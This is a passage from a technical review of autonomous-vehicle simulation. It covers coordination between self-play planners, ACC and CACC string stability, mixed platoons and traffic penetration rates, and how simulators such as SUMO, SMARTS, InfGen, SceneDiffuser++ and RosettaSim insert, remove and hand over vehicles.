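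This contrasts strikingly with Hanabi, but the five planners were hardly strangers, because they began with the same imitation training and the penalty kept them close to the same human-like driving. Wang and colleagues credit this for the result. Success fell when they replaced the other cars with recordings. They attribute the drop to replayed drivers not sharing the planner's conventions, for example when a merge depends on the other car making room. If so, the five planners do have conventions, and cross-play couldn't reveal them because all five have the same ones.

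### CoPark in the car park

Parking involves slower but tighter encounters. *CoPark* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a planner by self-play to reach an assigned space while other cars move around it. The planner starts from a path computed in advance. When another car comes close, it follows the planned speed less closely but mostly keeps the planned steering, so the car can stop or back up without losing its line into the space.

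Wei and colleagues tested a parking planner trained with copies of itself alongside those copies, IDM cars that slow down for it, and replayed cars that don't react. With IDM cars, it parked successfully in 84.7% of cases on one set of recorded car parks and 75.8% on another. With replayed cars, this fell to 79.7% and 69.8%. These drops of five and six percentage points are modest, especially since a replayed car doesn't stop for other cars in a narrow aisle.

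CoPark also learned to back out of an aisle to let another car leave, although its reward had no term for yielding. The cars in the Austin standoff needed a manoeuvre like this. But the other cars in these tests followed recorded routes or ran CoPark, so no other company's planner had to infer why the car was reversing.

### Pedestrians, scooters and trucks

SHRED and *Heterogeneous Self-play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues, 2026) extend self-play beyond cars to pedestrians, scooters and trucks. Because these agents differ physically, cars can learn things from them that they would not learn from other cars. A truck, for example, needs a long gap to stop. Cornelisse and colleagues group the highway paper with Gigaflow as methods that add reward terms by hand until the desired behaviour appears, which takes a lot of labour.

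Training with more varied agents should be more useful, but it still isn't cross-play. Trucks and cars that learn in the same simulation can develop shared conventions that a truck trained in another simulation might not follow.

### What cross-play by seed shows about different companies

Cross-play between seeds gives much better evidence that a method is bad than that it is good. If two runs of the same program can't coordinate, as in Hanabi, either one is very unlikely to coordinate with a rival's program. Hu and colleagues make this argument and call cross-play a proxy that is easy to run. But when the seeds do coordinate, the reason could be the training method, reward or data they share.

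How well a planner copes with strangers also depends on which strangers it meets. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) compares a Hanabi program written by the AI model Fable with OBL L4, an agent trained with a method designed for coordinating with strangers. The two score similarly with one set of bots, but with another bot, which follows conventions from human players, Fable's program scores 14.87 and OBL L4 only 5.19. Testing with only the first set would have made them look like equally good partners. Similarly, a robotaxi that coordinates well with one rival's cars could fail with another's.

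There are reasons to expect better results on roads than in Hanabi. Traffic law already settles many conventions, such as which side to drive on, while Hanabi leaves players to form their own. Every robotaxi company also has to make its cars work among people, which pushes their planners toward the same human habits, much as the anchor kept the five NOMAD planners alike. The CoSafe tests offer some support, since mixing three different driving networks did not make collisions or deadlocks more common. These shared rules and habits are weakest where people rely on a wave or eye contact, such as on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides.

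A direct test would be a cross-play matrix, which pairs each company's planner with every other company's. Austin's three fleets would need three pairings, each also run with the roles swapped, and a change to one company's software would require repeating two of them. Ten fleets would need 45 pairings. Even a complete matrix would miss jams that form only when cars from three different companies meet.

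Companies could also tell each other how their cars behave. When the researchers gave Fable a written description of the bot's conventions, its program's score rose from 14.87 to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot achieves with a copy of itself. A robotaxi company could publish a similar description of how its cars behave at a narrow gap, including when they wait, go and back up, so that rivals could prepare for them without access to the software.

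## What happens to traffic flow when following systems are mixed?

The tests described so far put a few vehicles together at a gap, a junction or a merge. On a busy road, when one car slows briefly, the cars behind have to slow in turn, and the dip in speed can reach drivers too far back to see the first car. The dip may fade after a few cars or grow until a car has to stop, depending on how each vehicle follows the one ahead.

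Adaptive cruise control (ACC) follows the car ahead automatically. A radar or camera measures the gap and the speed of the car ahead, and the system accelerates or brakes to keep a chosen distance. Most systems keep a constant time gap, so the distance grows with speed. The range in the international standard is 0.8 to 2.2 seconds, according to *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025). Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) adds radio messages between vehicles, so a car can react to the braking command of the car ahead before the gap starts to shrink.

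A line of vehicles has string stability if a speed disturbance shrinks as it passes back from car to car. Suppose each follower enlarges a dip in speed by 10%. The tenth follower's dip is then $1.1^{10}\approx2.6$ times the original, so if the first car slows by 5 km/h, the tenth follower slows by 13 km/h. If every third vehicle instead shrinks the dip by 20%, each group of three multiplies it by $1.1\times1.1\times0.8\approx0.97$. The dip then slowly dies out, with 72% of it left after thirty cars.

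### Slow and quick disturbances

Real cars have no single growth factor. It depends on the frequency of the disturbance, meaning how quickly the leader's speed rises and falls. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, approximate ACC with a simple rule:

$$\frac{dv}{dt}=k_1\,(s-s_0-Tv)+k_2\,(v_\ell-v)$$

Here $s$ is the gap, $s_0$ the gap at standstill, $T$ the time gap, $v$ the car's own speed and $v_\ell$ the speed of the car ahead. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ set how strongly the car corrects its distance and its speed. If the leader's speed swings up and down at a frequency of $\omega$ radians per second, the follower's speed swings by this many times as much:

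$$|G(\omega)|=\sqrt{\frac{k_1^2+k_2^2\omega^2}{(k_1-\omega^2)^2+(k_1T+k_2)^2\omega^2}}$$

One of their examples has a time gap of 1.5 s and sets both constants to 0.2. Leaving out its small sensor delay, the formula gives these results:

| Time from one dip to the next | Size of the dip after one car | After ten cars |
|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 1.03 times | 1.3 times |
| 20 s | 1.12 times | 3.1 times |
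| 10 s | 0.64 times | 0.01 times |

The same ten cars amplify slow disturbances and almost eliminate quick ones, so a system can pass a test at one frequency and fail at another. The rule is string stable at every frequency only if $k_1T^2+2k_2T\ge2$, which in this example requires a time gap of at least 2.3 s. A longer gap makes traffic smoother but takes up more road.

### Road tests of commercial ACC

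Most road tests of string stability are now several years old. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues drove seven 2018 models from two makes for more than 1,200 miles, fitted the rule to each, and found all seven string unstable. They then lined up seven identical ACC cars behind a lead car that slowed by 6 mph. The drop in speed grew to 25 mph in the last car, whose ACC then switched itself off. Korbmacher and colleagues put the final drop at 19 mph. The drop grew by an average of 23% per follower using the first figure, or 18% using the second.

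A string-unstable system can still damp some disturbances. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, studied a 2015 luxury electric car and found this to be true of a moderately long line of them.

Other tests mixed cars from different manufacturers, so the car-following software probably did differ. In a 2020 test described by Korbmacher and colleagues, five cars from four makers took 1.7 to 2.5 s to respond and showed clear signs of string instability. *openACC. An open database of car-following experiments* (2020) also reports instability in lines of cars from several manufacturers. In data from these experiments, short time gaps were associated with unstable lines and longer gaps with stable ones.

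Korbmacher and colleagues attribute the instability to manufacturers' preference for smooth, comfortable driving, which makes the systems slow to respond. The problem therefore isn't inherent in automation. *Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow* (2022) lists a test of an 11-car line that also found that instability depends on how each maker implements its ACC. In a 2018 experiment, one car with a suitable controller smoothed the stop-and-go waves of about twenty human drivers on a circular track. Radio communication between cars, which CACC adds to ACC, also helps. In a 2014 test of four cars equipped with both systems, the line was unstable with ACC and stable with CACC.

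Recent simulations give different results for ACC's effect on traffic because they model different systems, and each result could be correct for the system modelled. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026) used one commercial system for 24 following vehicles, and in one scenario its measure of near-stops rose from 0.086 with human drivers to 0.405 with ACC. In *Understanding Heterogeneity of Automated Vehicles and Its Traffic-level Impact* (2024), disturbances in a 20-vehicle line became smaller as the share of ACC cars rose.

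### Platoons with three different controllers

Ghiro, Franceschini and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous CACC Coexistence*, simulated radio-linked platoons whose members ran three CACC algorithms. The algorithms really do differ, in their formulas, in the distance they keep and in the information they need:

| Controller | Distance to the car ahead | What it needs to know from others |
|---|---|---|
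| Ploeg | A time gap of 0.5 s, or 14 m at 100 km/h | Position, speed and commanded acceleration of the car ahead |
| PATH | The same at any speed | The same facts about the car ahead, plus the leader's speed and commanded acceleration |
| GSBL | The same at any speed | Positions and speeds of the cars ahead and behind, plus a reference speed, here taken from the leader |

The ordinary ACC in the study used a time gap of 1.2 s, or 33 m at 100 km/h. PATH and GSBL platoons needed roughly 5 m per car, far below the safe following distances calculated earlier for cars without radio.

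The controllers needed two changes before they could work together. PATH is designed for platoons in which every car follows one leader in the same way, and a Ploeg car in the middle breaks that pattern. The PATH cars behind it oscillated more when they kept using the distant leader's data. Each car therefore treats the nearest car ahead with a different controller as its leader. GSBL's emergency mode was also designed for platoons in which every car runs GSBL, so it needed a new trigger. The mode now switches on when the leader commands braking of 2 m/s² or more, or when the car closes in on a vehicle less than 4 m ahead.

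The simulated cars were less independent of each other than robotaxis from rival companies are. Each car needs information about which controller the others run, and Ghiro and colleagues note that the standard messages cars exchange today don't include this. The simulation also assumed reliable radio communication, with at least ten updates a second.

The first tests used single platoons of 4, 8 and 16 vehicles, with every combination of controllers in the two shorter lengths and 1,000 random combinations in the longest. In the speed-change test, the lead car's speed varied between 90 and 110 km/h every 10 s. In the emergency test, the lead car braked from 100 km/h to a standstill at 8 m/s². The researchers compared each car's smallest gap with the smallest gap in a platoon where every vehicle used that car's controller.

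No platoon crashed in either test, but some gaps became much smaller. The largest loss of gap during emergency braking was 1.8 m with four cars, 2.8 m with eight and 3.7 m with sixteen. Ghiro and colleagues consider the mixed platoons highly safe, which seems generous for the longest ones. The car that lost 3.7 m ran GSBL, which normally keeps a gap of only about 5 m, so it would have had little more than a metre left. In platoons of four and eight cars that combined only Ploeg and PATH, no car lost more than 0.75 m.

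The speed-change test is weaker evidence of string stability because it used a single period of 10 s, at which even the unstable ACC rule in the example above damps disturbances.

GSBL also caused the main loss of efficiency. It balances the gap ahead against the gap behind, so when a Ploeg car follows at its longer gap, the GSBL car drops back and the platoon gets longer. In the braking test, two GSBL cars followed by a Ploeg car took up as much road as three Ploeg cars. The platoon was shorter when the Ploeg car was in front.

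The larger test simulated platoons on a three-lane, 10 km ring road, among ordinary ACC cars that could change lanes. The researchers varied traffic density, platoon length and the share of vehicles in platoons (25%, 50% or 75%), and ran 3,800 simulations. More and longer platoons increased throughput, the number of vehicles passing per hour. This was still true when platoons mixed controllers, and throughput was always higher with mixed platoons than with all-Ploeg ones. Speeds varied slightly more in mixed platoons than in uniform ones.

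Some high-density runs ended in collisions and are excluded from the throughput figures. Every collision happened in a scenario with GSBL cars. Some resulted from poor following by GSBL or ACC cars, and others from aggressive lane changes by cars outside the platoons. Uniform GSBL platoons also crashed, so mixing cannot be the whole cause, and GSBL may be poorly suited to ordinary traffic.

The surrounding traffic was also easier for the platoons than real motorway traffic. Ghiro and colleagues chose settings that made the ACC string stable, unlike the commercial systems in the road tests, and they included no human drivers.

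### How results change with the share of automated cars

Studies of mixed traffic usually report results by penetration rate, the share of vehicles that are automated. *Microscopic Simulation of Heterogeneous Traffic Flow on Multi-Lane Ring Roads and Highways* (2025) combined human drivers, ACC cars without radio and connected CACC cars, with different rules for each group. The simulated humans used the IDM, the car-following formula given earlier, with added driving errors. The roads were a 1 km ring and a motorway with an on-ramp, each with 2,500 vehicles, 30% of them trucks.

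When 80% of drivers were human, automation made little difference to speed or travel time. Average motorway speed stayed near 21 m/s, compared with nearly 24.5 m/s when only 10% of drivers were human.

The safety results were less reassuring. At low shares of connected cars, mixed traffic had more conflicts, moments when two vehicles nearly collided, than all-human traffic. When 40% of drivers were human, conflicts fell below the all-human level once connected cars made up 40% of traffic on the ring and 50% on the motorway.

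On the ring, with 90% of cars automated, conflicts fell below the all-human level only when at least half of the automated cars, or 45% of all traffic, were connected. The ACC settings may be one reason. The study used 0.23 for $k_1$ and 0.07 for $k_2$, and by the condition above, ACC with those values is string stable only with a time gap of about 2.7 s, which is beyond the range in the international standard.

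Traffic flow also depends on the platooning strategy. *Platooning Connected, Autonomous, and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) compared three strategies in lines of 100 vehicles. When connected automated vehicles made up 30% of traffic or less, the conventional strategy clearly enlarged speed swings, while a strategy learned by trial and error controlled them better.

### Traffic without lanes

Some designs depend on nearly every car taking part. In lane-free traffic, connected cars ignore lane markings and use the whole width of the road. Each car moves as if its neighbours exerted forces on it, so a fast car approaching from behind can make a slower one move aside. *Can Human Drivers and Connected Autonomous Vehicles Co-exist in Lane-Free Traffic?* (Syed, Rostami-Shahrbabaki and Bogenberger, 2025) simulated this on a 1 km ring road as wide as three ordinary lanes.

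With only connected cars, the road carried up to 16,700 vehicles an hour. With only human drivers, who also ignored lanes, it carried 8,100. A small number of humans removed much of the advantage:

| Share of human drivers | Loss of traffic flow |
|---|---|
| 5% | 20% |
| 20% | 40% |
| 40% | Nearly half |

Human drivers don't respond to the nudges, so connected cars queue behind them and stop-and-go waves form. Syed and colleagues tried to reduce this by guiding connected cars into corridors between the human drivers, which improved flow by about 10% at best. Even with the corridors, major advantages appeared only once about 60% of the vehicles were connected automated cars.

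Syed and colleagues suggest that their human drivers can partly represent automated cars that don't coordinate. If so, a rival company's robotaxi could disrupt the system as much as a person would. But they acknowledge that the ring may exaggerate the disruption, since the same few human drivers keep getting in the way. The simulated connected cars also react faster than the humans (0.5 s versus an average of 1.5 s), so coordination does not account for all of the extra capacity of all-connected traffic over all-human traffic.

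### What a single penetration rate hides

The 10% and 20% example shows how little a penetration rate reveals about a line of traffic. Suppose twenty human drivers each enlarge a dip by 10%, and ten automated cars drive among them. The penetration rate is one third in every row of this table:

| What the automated cars do | Where they drive | A 1 km/h dip after thirty cars | The largest dip on the way |
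|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink the dip by 20% | Every third place | 0.7 km/h | 1.2 km/h |
| Shrink the dip by 20% | All at the back | 0.7 km/h | 6.7 km/h |
| Enlarge the dip by 20% | Anywhere | 42 km/h | 42 km/h |

The choice of algorithm changes the final dip by a factor of about 60. The order of the cars changes only the intermediate dips, because each car in the example multiplies the dip by a fixed factor. *Stochastic and Dynamic Fundamental Diagram for Mixed Traffic* (2026) reports that human drivers amplify large swings more than small ones, while automated cars respond about equally to both. In that case, the order of the cars also affects the final dip.

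Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026), in *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, describe the order with a second number, clustering intensity. If $P$ is the penetration rate and $O$ the clustering intensity, the probability that an automated car has another one directly behind it is

$$P+O\,(1-P)$$

When half the cars are automated and $O=0$, the probability that an automated car is followed by another automated car is 0.5, and automated cars drive in groups of two on average. When $O=0.6$, the probability is 0.8 and the average group has five cars.

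All the simulated cars used the same formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, with settings that depended on whether the car and the one ahead were human-driven or automated. These settings were fitted to more than ten million four-second pieces of recorded driving. In lines of 100 vehicles, disturbances grew most when automated cars were common and clustered. In the worst mixtures, one line in twenty enlarged a disturbance by a factor of about 3.5 or more at 10 m/s, and about 1.4 or more at 20 m/s. A factor of 3.5 requires growth of only 1.3% per car, far less than in the 2019 road test. These disturbances took about a minute or longer to rise and fall, so a short test with a few cars would probably miss them.

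Automated cars kept longer time gaps than humans at 10 m/s but shorter ones at 20 and 30 m/s, so a higher share of automated cars reduced flow in slow traffic and increased it in faster traffic. Lyu and colleagues caution that the shorter gaps may be partly due to where the cars were recorded, since many of the high-speed recordings came from motorways.

Penetration rate and clustering don't capture which company's software each car runs. Lyu and colleagues pooled all automated cars into one type, so their model treats a group of five identical cars the same as a group of five cars from different manufacturers. The CACC tests suggest that these groups could behave quite differently, and that changing the order of the cars in the mixed group could also change its behaviour.

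## How are vehicles added to and removed from a running simulation?

Many traffic-flow studies use ring roads, where the same vehicles go round for the whole run. On a city street, cars drive in from outside the map, pull out of parking spaces and turn off onto other roads. A simulator of city traffic therefore has to add vehicles (insertion) and take them out (removal) while the others keep driving.

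Inserting a vehicle can violate the assumptions of the safety proofs described earlier. The RSS proof requires a safe gap when the rear car sets off, and the protocol by Cai and colleagues requires every car to start with a safe backup plan. If a simulator puts a slow car 10 m in front of one travelling at 20 m/s, they may collide even though both planners follow their rules.

### Four events that look alike

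| Event | Example | What has to carry over |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle crosses the edge of the simulated area | A car arrives on a motorway from beyond the map | Its speed, its destination, and safe gaps ahead and behind |
| A vehicle comes into another's view | A car emerges from behind a bus | Everything, since the car was there all along |
| A vehicle starts or ends a trip | A parked car pulls out | Its position and size, since a parked car still takes up room |
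| Another algorithm takes control of a vehicle | A full planner replaces a simple rule before a junction | Speed, gaps, intention, and any memory that the new planner needs |

In a program, the first three can all be done by adding an entry to a list of vehicles or deleting one, so they are easy to confuse. For example, if the simulator deletes a car because a bus hides it, another car can drive through the space the hidden car should occupy.

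If the simulator removes a car and brings it back as a new one, other planners also lose what they had inferred about its driver. A planner may have inferred from several seconds of observations that the driver is assertive, and it then has to start again from its prior.

### How SUMO inserts a vehicle

SUMO checks for space before it adds a vehicle. SUMO's documentation lists five conditions:

1. The vehicle and the minimum gap in front of it do not overlap other vehicles or their minimum gaps.
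2. The vehicle is far enough behind the one ahead, according to its own car-following formula.
3. Any vehicle behind is far enough back, according to that vehicle's formula.
4. The new vehicle can brake for the next junction where it lacks priority.
5. It can brake for any stop on its schedule.

The second and third conditions suit mixed traffic because SUMO applies each vehicle's own formula for a safe distance. But they work only for planners that have such a formula. FrenetiX, for example, chooses among trajectories and has no fixed following distance, so a researcher who connected it to SUMO would have to choose a distance for it.

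If any condition fails, the vehicle waits in a queue outside the road and SUMO tries again at later steps. Such delays are common even in moderate traffic. Suppose 1,200 vehicles an hour arrive at random at 20 m/s, which is one every 3 s on average. A strict rule requires the 40.4 m gap from the RSS example, or 2.02 s at this speed. If $\lambda$ is the arrival rate and $\tau$ the required time gap, and vehicle length is ignored, the share of arrivals that come too soon after the one before is

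$$1-e^{-\lambda\tau}=1-e^{-2.02/3}\approx 0.49$$

The rule delays even more vehicles than that, because holding one back brings it closer to the next. Queueing theory gives the share that has to wait as $\lambda\tau$, or 67%, and the average wait over all vehicles as

$$\frac{\lambda\tau^2}{2(1-\lambda\tau)}\approx 2.1\ \text{s}$$

A two-second delay hardly matters for a trip across town, but the rule also removes the short gaps between vehicles, which are the hardest for a planner to handle. A SUMO user noticed something similar when randomly timed vehicles reached a detector at the road entrance in a different pattern. In *vehicle entry policy*, a reply on SUMO's mailing list, Jakob suggested delayed insertion as a possible reason.

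A long time step makes the problem worse. SUMO can insert vehicles only at a time step, and its steps are 1 s apart by default. A required gap of 2.02 s therefore becomes 3 s, so at most 1,200 vehicles an hour can enter at one point. That equals the number arriving in the example, so the queue would tend to keep growing. Shorter steps help, and so does an option that moves the entry point along the road to make up for the rounding.

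Insertion can also change the mix of vehicles. A vehicle whose planner requires long gaps will wait longer to enter, and by default it holds up the vehicles queued behind it on the same stretch of road. SUMO can discard vehicles that have waited too long. With that setting, SUMO may discard cautious vehicles more often, which would make each fleet's share of the traffic differ from what the researcher specified.

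Users can switch off some or all of the checks, or force a vehicle into a chosen place at a chosen time. One combination of settings lets a vehicle enter at an unsafe speed, as long as emergency braking could still prevent a crash. This is useful for creating a specific near-miss, but it violates the starting condition of the RSS proof.

### Relocating stuck vehicles

SUMO also moves stuck vehicles further along their routes, a process called teleporting. If the first vehicle at a junction stays below 0.1 m/s for 300 s (the default), SUMO takes it off the road and puts it on the next stretch of its route if there is space. If there isn't, the vehicle stays off the road while SUMO moves it along the route at the average speed of the traffic there, then checks for space on the following stretch. A vehicle that reaches the end of its route this way never returns to the road.

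Relocation can hide a deadlock completely. In a circle of waiting cars, removing any one of them frees the rest. Two cars facing each other that would have been stuck forever are instead delayed by five minutes, and both may complete their trips. A researcher who looks only at arrivals and average travel times will see slow traffic but no deadlock.

SUMO's list of causes includes a situation similar to the Austin standoff, in which oncoming traffic may block a vehicle in a lane open in both directions. Because such lanes are prone to deadlock, SUMO has a separate setting for relocating vehicles from them sooner.

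Collisions can disappear in a similar way. SUMO's standard driving rules are meant to prevent collisions, but if one happens, SUMO by default relocates the rear vehicle at once. It prints a warning with the reason for each relocation and counts relocations in its road statistics, but its record of vehicle positions omits the vehicle until it returns.

A negative waiting limit turns off relocation for stuck vehicles. In *Teleporting Vehicle*, a 2021 exchange on the mailing list, a user who did this found that traffic jammed at roundabouts and stopped moving. The reply suggested, as a rule of thumb for large simulations, tolerating relocations below 0.1% of total traffic, but its writer knew of no studies supporting any such limit. Another exchange, *Are the data contains "Teleporting Vehicle" Trust-able*, mentions a relocation limit of 1 in 250 vehicles for a model of Berlin. It also suggests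 a better test, which is to change the waiting limit and see whether the results change.

These limits may be reasonable for estimating travel times across a city, but they are too loose for studying deadlocks. In a run with 10,000 vehicles, a 0.1% limit allows ten relocations, each of which could have ended a standoff between two fleets. A study of liveness should either turn relocation off or count every relocation of a stuck vehicle as a failure.

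### Handing a car to another algorithm

In the SMARTS simulator, a car can switch driving algorithms without being removed from the simulation. The switch happens in a "bubble", an area of the map that can stay in one place or travel with a chosen vehicle. Zhou and colleagues introduced bubbles so that demanding planners run only where close interaction matters, such as at a left turn across traffic, while simple rules control the other vehicles.

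SMARTS's *Bubbles*, part of its documentation, describes the handover:

1. The background traffic model drives the car into a buffer zone, called an airlock.
2. In the airlock, the new agent may begin to receive the car's observations, but the old model keeps control.
3. When the car enters the bubble itself, the new agent can take over.
4. Once the car has left both the bubble and the airlock, a traffic model takes control again.

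In *System and Method for Managing Flexible Control of Vehicles by Diverse Agents*, a Huawei patent on this method, Luo, Villella and colleagues (2022) explain why the airlock is necessary. The new agent may need $m$ steps to start its simulated sensors and $n$ steps of history before it can predict other vehicles, so the airlock must last at least $\max(m,n)$ steps. During that time the new agent calculates movements, but the simulator doesn't carry them out. Without this preparation, the car might suddenly swerve or brake when nothing in the surrounding traffic requires it.

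If a planner needs 1.1 s of history, a car moving at 20 m/s travels 22 m while the planner collects it. The default airlock margin in SMARTS is 2, presumably metres, which the car crosses in a single 0.1 s step. That is enough for a simple rule that reacts only to the present, but the researcher has to make the airlock longer for a planner that needs history.

This handover can preserve a vehicle's speed and memory but may lose the old model's plan. For example, if the old model has begun to slow down to let another car merge, the new agent can observe the slowing but not the reason for it, and may accelerate again just as the other car moves over. It would be safer to delay the handover until neither car depends on the other, or to pass on the current plan as well.

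SMARTS can also reuse one agent for every vehicle that enters a bubble, which saves the time needed to start a new one. However, an agent with memory would need a reset between vehicles, or it might treat observations from the previous vehicle as if they came from the current one.

After an agent has driven a recorded car through a bubble, the car is usually no longer where the recording places it, so it can't return to its recorded path without a visible jump. SMARTS instead hands the car to a simple traffic model, which tries to drive it to its original destination without collisions.

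### InfGen

Rules such as SUMO's keep an insertion safe, but the user still has to decide when and where vehicles arrive. Newer simulators learn this from recordings. They have to learn it because the usual recordings last only about nine seconds, and an ego vehicle that drives for longer leaves the recorded cars behind and ends up on empty streets.

InfGen, which Yang, Tan and Krähenbühl (2025), in *Long-term Traffic Simulation with Interleaved Autoregressive Motion and Scenario Generation*, built on the token model SMART, alternates between moving vehicles and changing which ones are present. Every half second it does the following:

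1. For each existing vehicle, it chooses a movement and a token that means either "keep" or "remove".
2. It chooses between adding a vehicle and returning to movement. If it adds one, it also chooses the position and heading, then makes the same choice again with the new vehicle in place.
3. When it chooses to return to movement, it deletes the vehicles marked for removal and the next half second begins.

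If $A_{t+1}$ is the set of vehicles after they have moved, $A'_{t+1}$ the set after additions and removals, and $M$ the map, the probability of a whole simulation is

$$\prod_{t} p_{\text{motion}}(A_{t+1}\mid M,A'_{0:t})\;p_{\text{scene}}(A'_{t+1}\mid M,A_{t+1})$$

Moving all existing vehicles before adding new ones is sensible because the model places each new vehicle according to the current positions of the others. Aimsun, a rule-based traffic simulator, uses the same order.

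Yang and colleagues compared InfGen with SMART and with CAT-K, a fine-tuned version of SMART, in simulations of 30 s. The two older models cannot add vehicles, so the researchers counted a car as entering when it came within a certain distance of the ego vehicle:

| Measure | SMART | CAT-K | InfGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the number of vehicles (lower is better) | 12.0 | 12.2 | 8.1 |
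| Growth of that error over time (lower is better) | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Realism of the number entering (higher is better) | 0.571 | 0.584 | 0.627 |
| Realism of the distance at which they enter (higher is better) | 0.337 | 0.337 | 0.317 |

InfGen kept the number of vehicles closer to reality, but it was slightly less accurate about where they entered and sometimes put them outside the driving lanes. All three models scored almost the same with insertion and removal turned off, so a test of movement alone would not reveal that the streets were emptying.

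### SceneDiffuser++

*SceneDiffuser++* (Tan, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) treats presence as one more property to predict, like position or speed. The model, developed at Waymo, fills in a table with a row for each possible agent and a column for each moment. Each cell holds the agent's position, heading, size and type, and a number $v$, called validity, that runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). A change in $v$ from 0 to 1 means that a vehicle has appeared or come into view, and a change back to 0 means that it has left or is hidden.

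The model is a diffusion model, which starts with random numbers and removes the noise in stages. At each stage it multiplies an agent's other properties, $\mathbf{f}$, by the predicted validity:

$$\mathbf{f}\leftarrow v\,\mathbf{f}$$

The values for an agent that is probably absent therefore shrink towards zero, rather than staying random and possibly misleading the next stage. The model learns that an absent agent is absent, but learns nothing from its position. Rounding the validity to 0 or 1 at each stage instead made the number of vehicles entering much less realistic.

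Using one number for all these events is simple, but it doesn't distinguish a hidden car from one that has left for good. The hidden car has no meaningful position until it returns. If it stays hidden for longer than the model's history, the model would presumably bring it back as a different car.

Tan and colleagues let one algorithm drive the ego vehicle and another move everything else, and tried all nine combinations of three algorithms. In six of the nine, the two algorithms really differed. The results below come from 60-second simulations with an IDM car as the ego vehicle. Each figure is a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the simulated values differ from recorded ones, with zero for a perfect match:

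| What moved the other road users | Number entering | Number leaving | Collision rate | Average of eight measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 0.636 | 0.513 | 0.365 | 0.479 |
| SceneDiffuser, an earlier version without insertion | 0.703 | 0.577 | 0.378 | 0.480 |
| SceneDiffuser++ | 0.195 | 0.206 | 0.436 | 0.288 |

Removing vehicles matters as much as inserting them, as the earlier version shows. It had to keep every agent close to the ego vehicle, and in long simulations the agents all tended to stop moving. A researcher could easily mistake this for a deadlock, although no car was waiting for another.

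### RosettaSim

Xiao, Feng and Yan (2026), in *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling*, use a similar alternation but start from a small language model already trained on text. Their simulator, RosettaSim, first moves all existing vehicles, each independently of what the others choose in that step. It then adds vehicles one at a time, choosing a type (car, pedestrian or cyclist), then a square on a 3 m grid, then a heading, until it produces a token that means "stop". If $S_t$ is the scene at time $t$, $\tilde S_{t+1}$ the scene after movement, $\tilde s^{\,i}_{t+1}$ the new state of vehicle $i$, and $C$ the map, then

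$$p(S_{t+1}\mid S_t,C)=p_{\text{agent}}(S_{t+1}\mid\tilde S_{t+1},C)\prod_{i=1}^{N_t}p(\tilde s^{\,i}_{t+1}\mid S_t,C)$$

The number of vehicles, $N_t$, can change at every step.

Xiao and colleagues also criticise earlier papers for measuring realism by comparing each simulation with all recordings together. A motorway scene could then score lower because most recorded traffic is slow. Their method first finds the recorded scenes most similar to the simulated one. In short simulations, where a standard score exists, it correlated with that score more closely than the older approach did (0.83 compared with 0.74).

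They combine the realism of vehicle behaviour, $B$, with that of the numbers entering and leaving, $F$, as

$$\frac{2BF}{B+F}$$

This average is low if either part is low, so a model can't make up for empty streets with very smooth driving.

| Model | Adds vehicles? | Entering and leaving | Behaviour | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | No | 0.718 | 0.760 | 0.738 |
| CAT-K | No | 0.719 | 0.758 | 0.738 |
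| InfGen | Yes | 0.764 | 0.697 | 0.729 |
| RosettaSim | Yes | 0.785 | 0.741 | 0.762 |

InfGen scores better overall than SMART and CAT-K in its own paper but worse than both here. All three papers on learned insertion introduced new measures, and each reported that its own model did best. The rankings are therefore less reliable than the finding common to all three papers, that a model without insertion gets the number of vehicles wrong.

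RosettaSim's method of inserting vehicles would be hard to use in a safety test. It rejects a new vehicle that overlaps another but has no rule about following distance, so a car could appear a metre in front of a fast one. It also doesn't predict a new vehicle's initial speed. RosettaSim removes any vehicle that makes a physically unrealistic movement, such as an impossibly strong acceleration, which keeps the traffic stable but also deletes evidence that an algorithm has failed.

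None of the three models determines which company's software a new car runs, so a researcher who used one to generate Austin's traffic would have to assign each arriving car to a fleet separately.

### Why emptier scenes have fewer collisions

SceneDiffuser++ had the least realistic collision rate in the table above, even though it was much better at insertion and removal. Tan and colleagues give two reasons. First, their model plans four seconds of traffic at a time without information about what the ego vehicle will do in that period, so it can add a car directly on the ego vehicle's route. Second, in a simulation without insertion, the original vehicles continue along safe routes, so collisions are less likely.

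When SceneDiffuser++ drove both the ego vehicle and the traffic, planning every second instead of every four seconds made the collision rate more realistic, reducing its divergence from 0.419 to 0.312. But the number of vehicles entering became slightly less realistic, because the model then added only those due to enter in the next moment.

The second reason affects any comparison between simulators. A scene with 30 vehicles has 435 pairs that could collide. If half the vehicles leave and nothing replaces them, only 105 pairs remain, about a quarter of the original number. The planner may then seem to become safer as the simulation goes on, although its driving hasn't changed.

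In tests by Xiao and colleagues, SMART scored 0.96 for collisions, RosettaSim 0.88 and InfGen 0.85, on a scale where 1 is the most realistic. They attribute SMART's lead to its thinning traffic. That is plausible, but badly placed new vehicles could also explain part of the difference, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Reporting collisions per encounter, along with the number of vehicles present, would make such results easier to interpret.

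### Crashes that the simulator causes

The Tartu study, in which self-play planners drove among IDM cars, shows how much inserting vehicles can distort a safety result. Sisask and colleagues inspected 56 failures and found that in 20% of them (about 11), a vehicle had appeared in front of the ego vehicle or inside it. Some of the other failures involved only the edge of the road, so these sudden appearances make up a larger share, about a third, of the failures they trace to another vehicle.

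They don't explain why the vehicles appeared there. Perhaps a recorded car enters the simulation where and when the original sensors first detected it. The ego vehicle may already be there if it has driven differently than in the recording.

The better-performing of the two Tartu planners had similar cases in the CARLA simulator. One of its test routes began with the car already in a collision, and the only pedestrian the car hit had appeared on the road close to it. A similar problem can happen in SMARTS because its *Scenario Studio* doesn't check whether starting positions overlap. If they do, the simulator detects a collision immediately and ends the run.

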